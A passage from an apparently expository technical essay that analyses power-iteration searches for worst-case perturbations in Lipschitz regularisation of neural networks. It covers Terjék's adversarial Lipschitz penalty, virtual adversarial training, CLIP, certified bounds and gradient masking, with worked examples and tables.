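An obvious approach would be to start at $r=0$ and follow the gradient of $d$ uphill, but there is no gradient to follow. The distance is zero at $r=0$ and can't be negative anywhere, so $r=0$ is a minimum, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. The first term of the Taylor expansion that distinguishes one direction from another is therefore the second-order term:

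$$d(r)\approx\tfrac12\,r^{\mathsf T}Hr.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $d$ at $r=0$. It is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix rescales without turning. The scale factors are the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and none of them is negative because $d$ has a minimum at $r=0$. If $r$ has components $c_i$ along the eigenvectors, then $d(r)\approx\frac12\sum_i\lambda_ic_i^2$. For a fixed length of $r$, this sum is largest when $r$ lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so this leading eigenvector is the worst direction.

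For CIFAR-10 the Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, and for colour images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels it has about $10^{13}$. Power iteration avoids writing it down, because it needs only the product of $H$ with a vector. It starts from a random unit vector $u$ and repeats

$$u\leftarrow\frac{Hu}{\|Hu\|}.$$

Each multiplication enlarges the component along the leading eigenvector more than any other component, so $u$ gradually turns towards it.

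A finite difference supplies the product. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as $r$ moves, so one can take a step of length $\xi$ along $u$ and compare the gradients at its two ends:

$$Hu\approx\frac{\nabla d(\xi u)-\nabla d(0)}{\xi}=\frac{\nabla d(\xi u)}{\xi}.$$

The gradient at zero vanishes, which saves one evaluation. Rescaling to unit length then cancels the $\xi$ in the denominator and leaves the update formula

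$$u_{i+1}=\frac{\nabla d(\xi u_i)}{\|\nabla d(\xi u_i)\|},\qquad r=\varepsilon u_k.$$

In code, the search looks like this:

```
fx = f(x)
u  = random unit vector

repeat k times:
    r = xi * u
    d = distance between fx and f(x + r)
    g = gradient of d with respect to r
    u = g / length of g

return u
```

The search has two settings. The step $\xi$ determines how far from $x$ the network's gradient is taken, and $k$ is the number of rounds, each of which requires one forward and one backward pass. The length $\varepsilon$ is used only after the search, to compute the Lipschitz ratio between $x$ and $x+\varepsilon u_k$ for the penalty.

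Both methods normally use $k=1$, but their step sizes $\xi$ differ by a factor of ten million. Terjék set $\xi=10$ for both image generators, whereas Miyato, Maeda and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ throughout *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). A shorter step makes a finite difference more accurate until rounding interferes. On CIFAR-10, a step of $10^{-6}$ in a random direction changes a typical pixel value by about $2\times10^{-8}$. 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so rounding would erase most such changes to pixel values in that range.

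The finite difference isn't strictly necessary, because $Hu$ can be computed exactly. Miyato and colleagues noted in 2015 that a method for doing so had existed since 1994, but they didn't use it because it was awkward to program in some deep learning software of the time.

### The kink at zero

The critic's penalty uses the Euclidean distance between outputs, which is not smooth at $r=0$. For the one-dimensional function $f(x)=3x$, the distance is $d(r)=3|r|$, which has slope $-3$ for $r<0$ and $3$ for $r>0$. It therefore has no gradient or Hessian at $r=0$.

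Terjék acknowledges that the derivation fails for some distances, such as the sum of absolute differences, and suggests using the Euclidean distance in the search instead. But the Euclidean distance also has a kink, and for a critic, which has a single output, the two distances are identical.

No true distance could satisfy the assumption. Suppose the distance between nearby outputs were smooth at zero, so that it was at most $C$ times the square of the gap between them. If we divide a gap of 1 into $n$ equal pieces, each piece would have a distance of at most $C/n^2$, so by the triangle inequality the whole gap would have a distance of at most $C/n$. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, the distance between two different outputs would have to be zero.

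The update still works because it uses only the direction of the gradient. The squared distance $d^2$ has gradient $2d\,\nabla d$, which points the same way as $\nabla d$ wherever $d$ is not zero. A search on $d$ therefore takes exactly the same steps as a search on $d^2$, for any network and any $\xi$. The squared distance has no kink at zero if $f$ is smooth at $x$, so the Taylor argument is valid for it. Close to $x$, the output changes by approximately $Jr$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, and so

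$$d(r)^2\approx\|Jr\|^2=r^{\mathsf T}J^{\mathsf T}J\,r.$$

The Hessian of the squared distance is $2J^{\mathsf T}J$, and the factor 2 drops out on rescaling.

The same result follows from the unsquared distance without any Hessian. The gradient of $\|Jr\|$ is

$$\frac{J^{\mathsf T}Jr}{\|Jr\|},$$

a special case of a formula that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give for other norms as well. Put $r=\xi u$ and rescale, and the update becomes $J^{\mathsf T}Ju/\|J^{\mathsf T}Ju\|$. This is power iteration on $J^{\mathsf T}J$. The forward pass applies $J$, which gives the change in output, and the backward pass applies $J^{\mathsf T}$, which carries that change back to the input.

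The leading eigenvector of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ is the top right singular vector of $J$, the unit vector that $J$ stretches most. It is stretched by the spectral norm of $J$, which is also the limit of the local Lipschitz constant as the radius shrinks, so power iteration searches for the right direction when displacements are short. When $d$ has a kink at zero, however, the finite difference no longer approximates a second derivative. $\nabla d(\xi u)$ doesn't shrink to zero with $\xi$, so dividing it by $\xi$ would give a quantity that grows without limit. This does no harm, because the code never performs the division.

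### The Hessian for class probabilities

Virtual adversarial training measures the change in a classifier's output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the classifier gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$ at $x$ and $q_i$ at $x+r$, the divergence is $\sum_ip_i\log(p_i/q_i)$. This is not a true distance, because it is not symmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality. It can therefore be smooth at zero, so the original derivation works as stated.

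Its Hessian at $r=0$ is the Fisher information matrix, as Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, explain:

$$H=\sum_ip_i\,g_ig_i^{\mathsf T},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of $\log p_i$ with respect to the input. It can also be written in terms of the logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. If $J$ is now the Jacobian of the logits, then

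$$H=J^{\mathsf T}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\mathsf T}\big)J.$$

Apart from the factor 2, the only change from the squared distance between logits is the matrix in the middle, which weights the classes by their probabilities. If class $i$ is drawn with probability $p_i$, then $u^{\mathsf T}Hu$ is the variance of the rate at which the drawn class's logit changes along $u$.

This weighting makes the divergence insensitive where the classifier is confident. For logistic regression with weight vector $\theta$ and predicted probability $p$, the second-order formula of Miyato and colleagues becomes $H=p(1-p)\,\theta\theta^{\mathsf T}$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 when $p=0.99$, so the same slope contributes about 25 times less to the divergence at the confident input.

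With more than two classes, the weighting can also change which direction the search finds. Suppose that near some input the logits of three classes vary as $x_1$, $-x_1$ and $5x_2$, and that the classes have probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The Euclidean distance between logits changes fastest along $x_2$, at a rate of 5 compared with 1.41 along $x_1$. For the KL divergence, the variance is 0.99 along $x_1$ but only 0.25 along $x_2$, because the class with the steep logit has a probability of only 0.01. The two searches would therefore return perpendicular directions, $x_2$ for the Euclidean distance and $x_1$ for the KL divergence.

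Each step of the search runs the displaced input through the network, subtracts the original input's class probabilities from the new ones, and propagates the difference back through the logits to the input.

Zhao and colleagues found the same eigenvector without a finite difference, by computing $Hu$ exactly as $\sum_ip_i(g_i\cdot u)\,g_i$. This requires the gradient for every class. On CIFAR-10, their power iteration took 0.28 seconds, compared with 1.49 seconds for a full eigendecomposition. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the full decomposition was infeasible and power iteration took 48 seconds. They cut this to about 3 seconds by sampling classes in proportion to their probabilities instead of summing over all of them.

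One can also avoid iterating on the large matrix $H$. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects the vectors $\sqrt{p_i}\,g_i$ as the columns of a matrix $A$, so that $H=AA^{\mathsf T}$. The much smaller matrix $A^{\mathsf T}A$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and multiplying its leading eigenvector by $A$ gives the leading eigenvector of $H$. With ten classes, this means decomposing a 10 by 10 matrix. However, computing $A$ requires a gradient for each class, whereas one step of power iteration needs only one backward pass.

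### A worked example and the rate of convergence

For example, the function $f(x_1,x_2)=(3x_1,x_2)$ has Jacobian $J=\operatorname{diag}(3,1)$. It stretches the first axis by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so the worst perturbation direction is $(1,0)$. We start the search halfway between the axes, at $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$.

The distance is $d(r)=\sqrt{9r_1^2+r_2^2}$, and its gradient is $(9r_1,r_2)/d(r)$. At $r=\xi u$ the gradient is $(9,1)/\sqrt{10}$ for any $\xi$, because the function is linear. Rescaling to unit length gives $(9,1)/\sqrt{82}$. The next step multiplies the first component by 9 again and, after rescaling, gives $(81,1)/\sqrt{6562}$.

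| Steps | Direction | Angle from the best direction | Stretch $\|Ju\|$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.707, 0.707) | 45° | 2.236 |
| 1 | (0.994, 0.110) | 6.3° | 2.984 |
| 2 | (0.9999, 0.0123) | 0.7° | 2.9998 |

Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the two largest singular values of $J$. Each step multiplies the ratio of the component along the second singular vector to the component along the first by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$, which is $1/9$ in the example. The gap between the stretch and its maximum is eventually multiplied by the square of that factor, $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^4$, at each step, because the stretch is flat to first order around its maximum. The gap falls from 0.0163 after one step to 0.0002 after two, a factor of about 80.

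Convergence is slow when the two singular values are close. If $J$ were $\operatorname{diag}(3,2.9)$, power iteration would need 34 steps to reduce the second component to a tenth of the first. But $J$ would stretch every direction by at least 2.9, so the ratio found would never be more than about 3 per cent too low. With only two singular values and a start that has equal components along both singular directions, one step always finds at least 94 per cent of the maximum ratio. One step can find less when there are more singular values. For example, if nine others all equal 0.66 times the largest, it finds only 80 per cent of the maximum from a start with equal components.

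The search fails if the start is exactly orthogonal to the answer. From $(0,1)$, multiplying by $J^{\mathsf T}J=\operatorname{diag}(9,1)$ gives $(0,1)$ again, so the stretch stays at 1 at every step. A random start has zero probability of being orthogonal, and in practice rounding errors usually introduce a small component in the right direction, which then grows. If the start doesn't change the output, the gradient of the distance is $0/0$ and the search needs a new start.

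The sign of the result is arbitrary, since $u$ and $-u$ give the same stretch. Zhao and colleagues wanted to raise a classifier's loss, so they reversed any perturbation that didn't raise it. Terjék's search doesn't check this, so the random start determines the sign.

### Why one step goes so far

In a network with ten outputs, $J^{\mathsf T}J$ has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues, however many inputs there are. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions therefore lies almost entirely in directions that have no first-order effect on the output. The first multiplication by $J^{\mathsf T}J$ removes the vector's components in those directions, leaving a vector in a space of at most ten dimensions.

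Suppose that one singular value is 3, nine are 1 and the rest are 0, and that the start has equal components along all 3,072 singular directions. The stretch is 0.08 before the first step, 2.86 after it and 2.998 after the second. The first step accounts for nearly all of the improvement because it removes the components along directions with singular value 0. Later steps only increase the share of the largest of the ten remaining components.

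The experiments of Miyato and colleagues in 2017 fit this pattern. Their penalty rose sharply with the first iteration, then levelled off. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, the test error was 14.18 per cent with one iteration, 14.19 with two and 14.25 with four. They concluded that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian must be much larger than the second, and warned that this might not hold for other datasets or models. The levelling-off is weaker evidence for such a gap than they suggest, because further steps would also gain little if the leading eigenvalues were almost equal. Every direction left after the first step would then be nearly as bad as the worst. Roth and colleagues maintain that a single iteration does not in general approximate the top singular vector well enough.

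### A critic needs only one step

For a critic, the question of how many steps to take largely disappears. The output is a single number, so the Jacobian is one row, the gradient $\nabla f$. The matrix $J^{\mathsf T}J$ then has only one direction with a non-zero eigenvalue, and there is no second singular value to slow convergence. Differentiating the distance $|f(x+r)-f(x)|$ gives

$$\nabla d(r)=\pm\nabla f(x+r),$$

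with a plus sign if the displacement raised the score and a minus sign if it lowered it. This formula is exact and doesn't depend on $r$ being small. One step from a random start $u_0$ therefore returns plus or minus the critic's input gradient at $x+\xi u_0$, scaled to length 1.

For the linear critic with $w=(3,4)$, power iteration takes one step to reach $(0.6,0.8)$ from $(1,0)$, or $(-0.6,-0.8)$ from $(-1,0)$. Further steps change nothing, because the critic's gradient is the same everywhere.

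For a curved critic, further steps change where the search takes the gradient. For example, the steepest direction of $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+\frac12x_2^2$ at the origin is $(1,0)$. With $\xi=1$ and a start at $(0,1)$, the first step finds the gradient $(2,1)$ at $(0,1)$ and returns $(0.894,0.447)$. The second step takes the gradient at that new point and returns $(0.976,0.218)$. With $\xi=0.01$, the first step alone returns $(1.000,0.005)$, which is closer to the steepest direction than the result of two steps with $\xi=1$.

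Terjék's $\xi=10$ is a long step for CIFAR-10, enough to move every pixel value by about 0.18. The search therefore uses the critic's gradient at a visibly noisy copy of the image. If that gradient differs from the one at the original image $x$, the search returns a direction that isn't the steepest at $x$. This error depends on how curved the critic is. Terjék saw no significant effect from changing $\xi$ in any of the tasks, but did not report the values compared.

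Terjék also compared 0, 1 and 5 steps on a toy problem, in which a network with two inputs and one output had to approximate a ring-shaped function without exceeding a slope of 1. After inspecting maps of the gradient norm, Terjék judged 5 steps to be the best. Steps after the first could move the point at which the search took the gradient, so that it lay in a steep direction instead of a random one. They could not have brought $u$ closer to a leading eigenvector, because the network had a single output.

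A critic could also skip the random start. One backward pass at $x$ gives $\nabla f(x)$, which is the exact worst direction for very short displacements, and takes no more computation than one step of the search. Iteration on $J^{\mathsf T}J$ matters mainly for networks with several outputs, such as the classifiers for which Miyato and colleagues designed it.

### Other norms

So far both distances have been Euclidean. The Wasserstein distance can be defined using any distance between inputs, and research on adversarial examples often limits the largest change to any single pixel value. A different input norm changes which displacement is worst, as the critic with $w=(3,4)$ shows.

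| Norm for input displacements | Worst direction | Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Euclidean | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| Largest absolute value | (1, 1) | 7 |

If the sum of the absolute changes is limited, the score rises most when only the input with the steepest slope changes. If only the largest change is limited, every input should change by the full amount in whichever direction raises the score. If the Euclidean length of the perturbation is limited, each input should change in proportion to its slope.

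Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use a generalised power method, which they credit to Boyd, that covers all these cases. The $p$-norm of a vector is $(\sum_i|v_i|^p)^{1/p}$. It is the sum of absolute values for $p=1$, the Euclidean length for $p=2$ and, in the limit, the largest absolute value for $p=\infty$. To maximise the $q$-norm of the output change for a given $p$-norm of the displacement, the method repeats

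$$u\leftarrow\psi_{p^*}\big(J^{\mathsf T}\psi_q(Ju)\big),\qquad\psi_a(z)=\operatorname{sign}(z)\,|z|^{a-1},$$

and rescales $u$ to $p$-norm 1 each time. The function $\psi_a$ acts on each component separately, and $p^*$ is the number for which $1/p+1/p^*=1$. When $p=q=2$, both functions leave their input unchanged and the method is ordinary power iteration on $J^{\mathsf T}J$.

If $d$ is the $q$-norm of the output difference, backpropagation applies $\psi_q$ and $J^{\mathsf T}$ automatically, so only the last line of the loop has to change. For a limit on the largest pixel change, $p^*=1$, and the line becomes `u = sign(g)`. The penalty must also measure $\|r\|$ in the new norm.

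For some combinations of norms, power iteration is not guaranteed to reach the maximum from almost every starting point. Computing the largest stretch exactly is NP-hard when the input norm is the largest absolute value and the output norm is either the Euclidean norm or the sum of absolute values. It is also NP-hard when the input norm is Euclidean and the output norm is the sum of absolute values. In these cases the iteration can stop at a direction that is far from the worst.

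For example, let $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1,\ x_1-x_2,\ x_2)$, and let each input change by at most 1. The worst displacement is $(1,-1)$, which changes the output by $(1,2,-1)$, a vector of length 2.45. If the search starts at the displacement $(1,1)$, the output changes by $(1,0,1)$, which has length 1.41. The backward pass turns this into $(1,1)$, and taking signs gives $(1,1)$ again, so the search stays where it started. Many other starts with two positive components, such as $(0.9,0.5)$, also end at $(1,1)$. With Euclidean norms, a search from $(0.9,0.5)$ would converge to the direction of $(1,-1)$.

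Khrulkov and Oseledets used the method to find a single perturbation that would mislead an image classifier on many images at once. They limited the largest pixel change and measured the effect on a hidden layer using the $q$-norm with $q=10$, a smooth approximation to the largest absolute value. Storing the Jacobian of one such layer for 64 images would have taken about 30 terabytes, but the iteration used only products with the Jacobian and nearly converged within about 60 steps.

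Terjék mentions their work among the methods that might extend adversarial Lipschitz regularisation to other norms. Terjék's experiments all used the Euclidean norm to measure input displacements.

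## How close does the search come to the true worst pair?

The ratio at any single pair is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the steepest pair a search finds has a ratio of 0.8, the constant is at least 0.8 but may be higher. So even when the adversarial Lipschitz penalty is zero at every sample, the ratio may still exceed $K$ at pairs the search did not try.

With the one-sided penalty, a poor search only makes the penalty too weak, because any ratio above 1 that it finds is a real violation. With the two-sided penalty, a poor search can also push the critic away from the correct slope. If the critic's slope is already 1 but the search returns a direction in which the ratio is 0.6, the penalty corrects a shortfall that doesn't exist, and training makes the critic steeper. Terjék suggested that a better search might make the two-sided version preferable.

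For simple functions, a proof can confirm that a search has found the steepest point. Earlier papers had given the Lipschitz constants of the sigmoid and softmax activation functions as 1. Luo and colleagues proved that the correct values are 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the softmax, and a numerical search for the steepest point gave the same values. The search alone could not have ruled out a steeper point elsewhere, and for a large network there is usually no proof that does.

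### Direction and distance

Even from a fixed sample $x$, the search can miss the worst partner. Too few iterations can give a poor direction, mainly in networks with several outputs. More iterations don't help if the Jacobian changes between $x$ and $x+r$, because the steepest direction at $x$ may not give the largest Lipschitz ratio at a distance.

Take a critic with two inputs,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=2\operatorname{clip}(x_1)+1.5\,x_2,$$

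where clip leaves values between −0.1 and 0.1 unchanged and replaces anything beyond by the nearer limit. At the origin the gradient is $(2, 1.5)$, so the steepest direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. For a displacement of length 0.1 this is also the worst direction, with a ratio of 2.5. For length 1 it gives only 1.1, because the first input stops mattering after 0.1. The worst displacement of length 1 is about $(0.1, 0.995)$, with a ratio of 1.69.

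With a longer search step, $\xi=1$, most random starts land where the first input has no effect, and the search returns $(0,1)$, which has a ratio of 1.5 at every length. That ratio is close to the best for length 1 but poor for length 0.1. No single direction is right for both lengths. Terjék calls the approximation "crude and cheap" and notes that it would be perfect only if the ratio were the same at every length.

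Choosing the length $\varepsilon$ is a separate problem. Terjék draws it at random because no fixed length detects every steep stretch, and two one-dimensional cases with $K=1$ show how well that works. In the early rise, the score climbs with slope 5 for the first 0.1 from the sample and is flat afterwards. In the late rise, the score is flat for a distance of 1 and then climbs with slope 5. The table assumes that the search has found the right direction, and its lower rows draw $\varepsilon$ uniformly from 0.1 to 10, Terjék's range for CIFAR-10.

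| | Early rise | Late rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at ε = 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Ratio at ε = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ratio at ε = 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Ratio at ε = 10 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Share of draws with a ratio above 1 | 4% | 88% |
| Average squared excess | 0.08 | 7.5 |
| Squared one-sided gradient penalty at the sample | 16 | 0 |

Random lengths penalise each rise in some of the draws, whereas a fixed length of 1 would penalise neither. The two penalties are very unequal, though, because 91 per cent of draws are longer than 1. Drawing the logarithm of $\varepsilon$ uniformly over the same range would penalise the early rise in 35 per cent of draws and the late rise in 45 per cent.

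In Terjék's toy problem with two inputs, the displacements were so short that the penalty was in effect a gradient penalty. At the sample in the table, it would never detect the late rise. But each training step penalised 1,024 points spread over a square of side 8, so other samples would have landed on the steep part. With images, no practical number of samples covers the space that densely, so longer displacements are also needed to find steep regions that the samples miss.

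The trained CIFAR-10 critic remained steep locally, with a gradient norm that settled at about 5 although the target was 1. Part of the excess may arise because the penalty is soft. The table also suggests that steepness over a short distance is barely penalised, since the early rise adds an average penalty of 0.08, compared with 16 under a gradient penalty of the same weight. Terjék's comparison with a critic trained with the one-sided gradient penalty at $\lambda=0.1$ fits this explanation. That critic also had a gradient norm of about 5, but the search found far more violations in it. So the two critics were about equally steep locally, but the one trained on pairs was flatter over longer distances.

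The penalty can miss a steep slope completely, however good the search is. The function $0.05\sin(100t)$ has slope 5 at $t=0$, but its values differ by at most 0.1, so two points at least 0.1 apart never have a ratio above 1. Terjék's shortest length is 0.1, so the penalty on this function is zero. Such a ripple can widen the gap between real and generated scores by at most 0.1, so it adds little to the critic's objective. It could still mislead the generator, which learns from the critic's gradient.

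### CLIP: a stored pool of pairs

Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation keeps one point of every pair at a training sample and starts a new search at each training step. Bungert and colleagues dropped both restrictions in CLIP, short for "Cheap Lipschitz Training". Their ideal objective contains the Lipschitz constant itself:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\operatorname{Lip}(f),$$

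where $T$ is the training set and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. There is no target constant, so the penalty charges for any slope above zero. Since nobody can compute $\operatorname{Lip}(f)$ for a realistic network, CLIP replaces it with the largest ratio in a stored pool of pairs, and keeps moving the pairs to make their ratios larger.

```
for each minibatch:
    for each pair (x, x') in the pool:
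        L  = |f(x) - f(x')| / |x - x'|
        x  = x  + tau * L * (gradient of L with respect to x)
        x' = x' + tau * L * (gradient of L with respect to x')

    loss = average training loss + lambda * (largest L in the pool)
    change the network's weights to reduce the loss
```

The step size is $\tau L$, where $L$ is the pair's current ratio, so a pair with a higher ratio moves further than one with a lower ratio and the same gradient. For the critic $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with $w=(3,4)$, start with the pair $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, whose ratio is 3. The gradient of the ratio is $(0,4)$ at the first point and $(0,-4)$ at the second. With $\tau=0.1$, the points move to $(1,1.2)$ and $(0,-1.2)$, and the ratio rises to 4.85, close to the maximum of 5. The pair only turns towards $w$, the gradient of $f$, because this critic is linear. On a curved function, the pair also moves towards steeper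 regions, which a search tied to a training sample cannot do.

Bungert and colleagues applied these updates to two images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network first classified both correctly, with more than 90 per cent confidence. After the updates, it assigned each image to the other's class with less than 30 per cent confidence. The pair had moved to the boundary between the classes, where outputs change quickly.

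The pool of pairs carries over from one minibatch to the next, so if the weights change slowly, each pair is improved over many small search steps instead of one. However, each weight update uses only the steepest pair in the pool, whereas Terjék's penalty averages over every sample whose Lipschitz ratio exceeds $K$.

CLIP also sets $\lambda$ automatically. The user chooses a target training accuracy, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ while accuracy is above the target and lowers it otherwise.

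### What the theorems about CLIP cover

The theorems show that as $\lambda$ grows, the training loss of the best network never falls and its Lipschitz constant never rises. As $\lambda$ tends to zero, the best network tends to one that fits the training data perfectly with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. As $\lambda$ tends to infinity, it tends to a constant function.

Two training examples are enough to show both limits. Let the inputs be 0 and 1, with labels 0 and 1 and squared-error loss. A function with slope $s$ between the two points has an average loss of at least $(1-s)^2/4$, so the total to minimise is $(1-s)^2/4+\lambda s$. The best slope is $1-2\lambda$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, this approaches 1, the smallest slope that fits both labels. Once $\lambda$ reaches 0.5, the best slope is zero and the function returns the mean of the labels, 0.5, everywhere.

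For small $\lambda$, the proof compares the best network with any network that fits the training data perfectly. The perfect fit has zero loss, so its objective value is $\lambda$ times its Lipschitz constant. The best network's objective value is no higher, so its Lipschitz constant is no larger than the perfect fit's, and its training loss goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. For large $\lambda$, the proof compares the best network with a constant network, whose objective value doesn't depend on $\lambda$. The best network's objective value can stay at or below that only if its Lipschitz constant shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ grows.

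Both results assume that the loss is never negative and is lower semi-continuous (its value at a limit is never above the limit of its values), that the outputs vary continuously with the weights, and that at least one choice of weights has a finite total cost. They also assume that the best weights converge as $\lambda$ changes. The result for small $\lambda$ needs some network with a finite Lipschitz constant to reach a training loss of exactly zero. This excludes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which approaches zero but never reaches it with finite weights. The result for large $\lambda$ needs an architecture that can represent a constant function.

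The larger gap is between the theorems and the algorithm. The theorems concern the true Lipschitz constant and the best possible weights, while CLIP estimates the constant by the largest ratio in a finite pool of pairs and trains the weights with stochastic gradient descent. Bungert and colleagues left to future work the question of how good this approximation is.

### What CLIP achieved in tests

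In a one-dimensional regression test, Bungert and colleagues fitted $\frac12\max(|x|-3,0)$ from 100 noisy points with two wide gaps. Without the penalty, the network oscillated strongly in the gaps. With $\lambda=10$ it was too smooth to fit the data, and smaller values of $\lambda$ brought it steadily closer to the true function. The pairs came from the whole interval, including the gaps, which is easy to do with one input.

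The classification tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The pool was built from 6,000 images held out of the training set and noisy copies of those images. The baselines were a network with no regularisation and one with a penalty on the squared weights, tuned to the same target accuracies. The table shows accuracy in per cent on clean test images, on images with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and under a 100-step PGD attack of Euclidean radius 2.

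| Method and target training accuracy | MNIST clean | MNIST noise | MNIST attack | Fashion clean | Fashion noise | Fashion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 89.8 | 71.8 | 25.3 | 92.0 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| Weight penalty, 95% | 89.0 | 71.4 | 25.4 | 91.2 | 26.9 | 3.5 |
| Weight penalty, 90% | 89.7 | 71.9 | 24.8 | 89.6 | 28.1 | 6.0 |
| Weight penalty, 85% | 87.2 | 72.3 | 24.9 | 85.4 | 34.2 | 10.2 |
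| CLIP, 95% | 90.7 | 70.3 | 24.4 | 91.9 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| CLIP, 90% | 91.6 | 78.0 | 36.2 | 88.9 | 23.3 | 13.0 |
| CLIP, 85% | 87.2 | 74.5 | 37.7 | 83.1 | 31.9 | 14.9 |

On MNIST, CLIP with a 90 per cent target raised accuracy under attack by 11 points and did best on clean images. With a 95 per cent target it gained nothing, probably because $\lambda$ had fallen to 0.01. On Fashion-MNIST, CLIP beat the weight penalty under attack at every target but did worse on random noise.

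The reported figures probably overstate robustness. For each model, Bungert and colleagues kept the checkpoint that was most robust to the PGD attack, then reported robustness to the same attack. They did the same for the baselines, so the ranking of the models is less affected than the figures themselves. The attack also looks poorly tuned. According to the published formula, each step changes every pixel by 0.25. Over 784 pixels, that gives a step with a Euclidean length of up to 7, while the ball being searched has a radius of 2. Steps that large jump across the ball instead of converging on its worst point. The table gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs.

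These results also don't show how close the pool came to the true worst pair. That would require a comparison with the exact Lipschitz constant or a guaranteed upper bound on it.

### Comparison with exact and certified constants

Splittgerber makes such a comparison for two small networks trained on a wine-quality dataset with 11 inputs. One network uses ReLUs and the other uses GroupSort, an activation function that sorts its inputs in small groups. The simplest lower bound was the largest gradient norm among 5 million grid points. The upper bounds came from the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds and from LipSDP, a widely used method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices.

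| | ReLU, two layers of 12 units | GroupSort, two layers of 24 units |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value on the grid | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 1.74 | 4.23 |
| LipSDP | 1.84 | 4.70 |
| Product of the layers | 5.86 | 6.10 |

The grid's estimate was within 4 per cent of the true Lipschitz constant for the ReLU network but more than 60 per cent too low for the GroupSort network. The grid values alone would not have distinguished the two cases. In 11 dimensions, five million points amount to only about four values per axis. The GroupSort network's local constant near the origin is 3.32, already twice the largest slope on the grid.

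This failure happened because the grid had no point in the right place. The direction of the displacement played no part, since the gradient norm covers all directions. Terjék's search can fail in the same way because it never moves $x$, and CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs instead of 11.

Methods for computing upper bounds can also be wrong. One variant of LipSDP returned 1.30 for the ReLU network, which is not a valid upper bound because the exact constant is 1.74.

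Exact methods are too slow for larger networks, so researchers have turned to certified local bounds, which the slope provably never exceeds within a given distance of one input. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls for such bounds because the layer product can be arbitrarily loose around a given input, particularly in standard image classifiers such as ResNet-110.

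Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant one layer at a time. If the network's input stays within a small ball, each unit's input stays within a limited interval, which limits the slopes its activation function can have. A ReLU whose input is always positive in the ball has slope 1 and is linear there. As the ball shrinks, more units become linear, and the upper bound falls towards the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over the same ball.

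In a 30-layer network with five inputs, the layer product was $3.07\times10^{10}$, while the Jacobian norm at the chosen centre, which is a lower bound on the largest local Lipschitz ratio, was 0.0015. The upper bound from the most accurate version of the method dropped sharply once the radius was down to 1/25, and was close to 0.0015 at the smallest radii. For displacements that short, the Jacobian norm at the centre therefore closely approximates the largest ratio.

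This is reassuring for very short displacements, but Terjék's displacements on CIFAR-10 have lengths of up to 10. The method of Xu and Sivaranjani also covers only fully connected feedforward networks so far, and Terjék's critic is convolutional. It is therefore unknown how close the search comes to the local constant of such a critic.

An alternative is to penalise an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant during training. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, use a semidefinite bound of the same type as LipSDP. They take a trained network, fix its output weights and which hidden units are active on each training example, and solve for the remaining weights exactly. The result never has a higher training objective than the starting network. A small penalty guarantees a small Lipschitz constant, which a search over pairs cannot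 do. However, the method is limited to networks with one hidden layer, and because the bound may exceed the true constant, it can penalise a network for being steeper than it is.

### Can training make a one-step search fail?

The errors described so far would arise with any fixed network. Training could add another, because the network changes in response to the search. The penalty can fall either because the network becomes flatter or because its gradients stop pointing towards its steep directions.

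Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines it as a state in which a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist. In an extreme case, rounding the input to a few coarse levels turns the network into a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the function rises by 0.5 for every 0.1 of input, its average slope is 5, which a pair of distant points would show. But a gradient-based search gets no direction in which to place the second point.

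Masking has already caused a dispute over Lipschitz estimates. The CLEVER score samples gradients around an image to estimate how large a perturbation a classifier can withstand. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) showed that masking makes the score too optimistic and objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the method uses so many randomly perturbed images that it is likely to escape the masked region. That may be a fair defence of CLEVER in practice, but it still leaves the score without a guarantee. The defence also applies less well to a training penalty that tries only one random start per sample.

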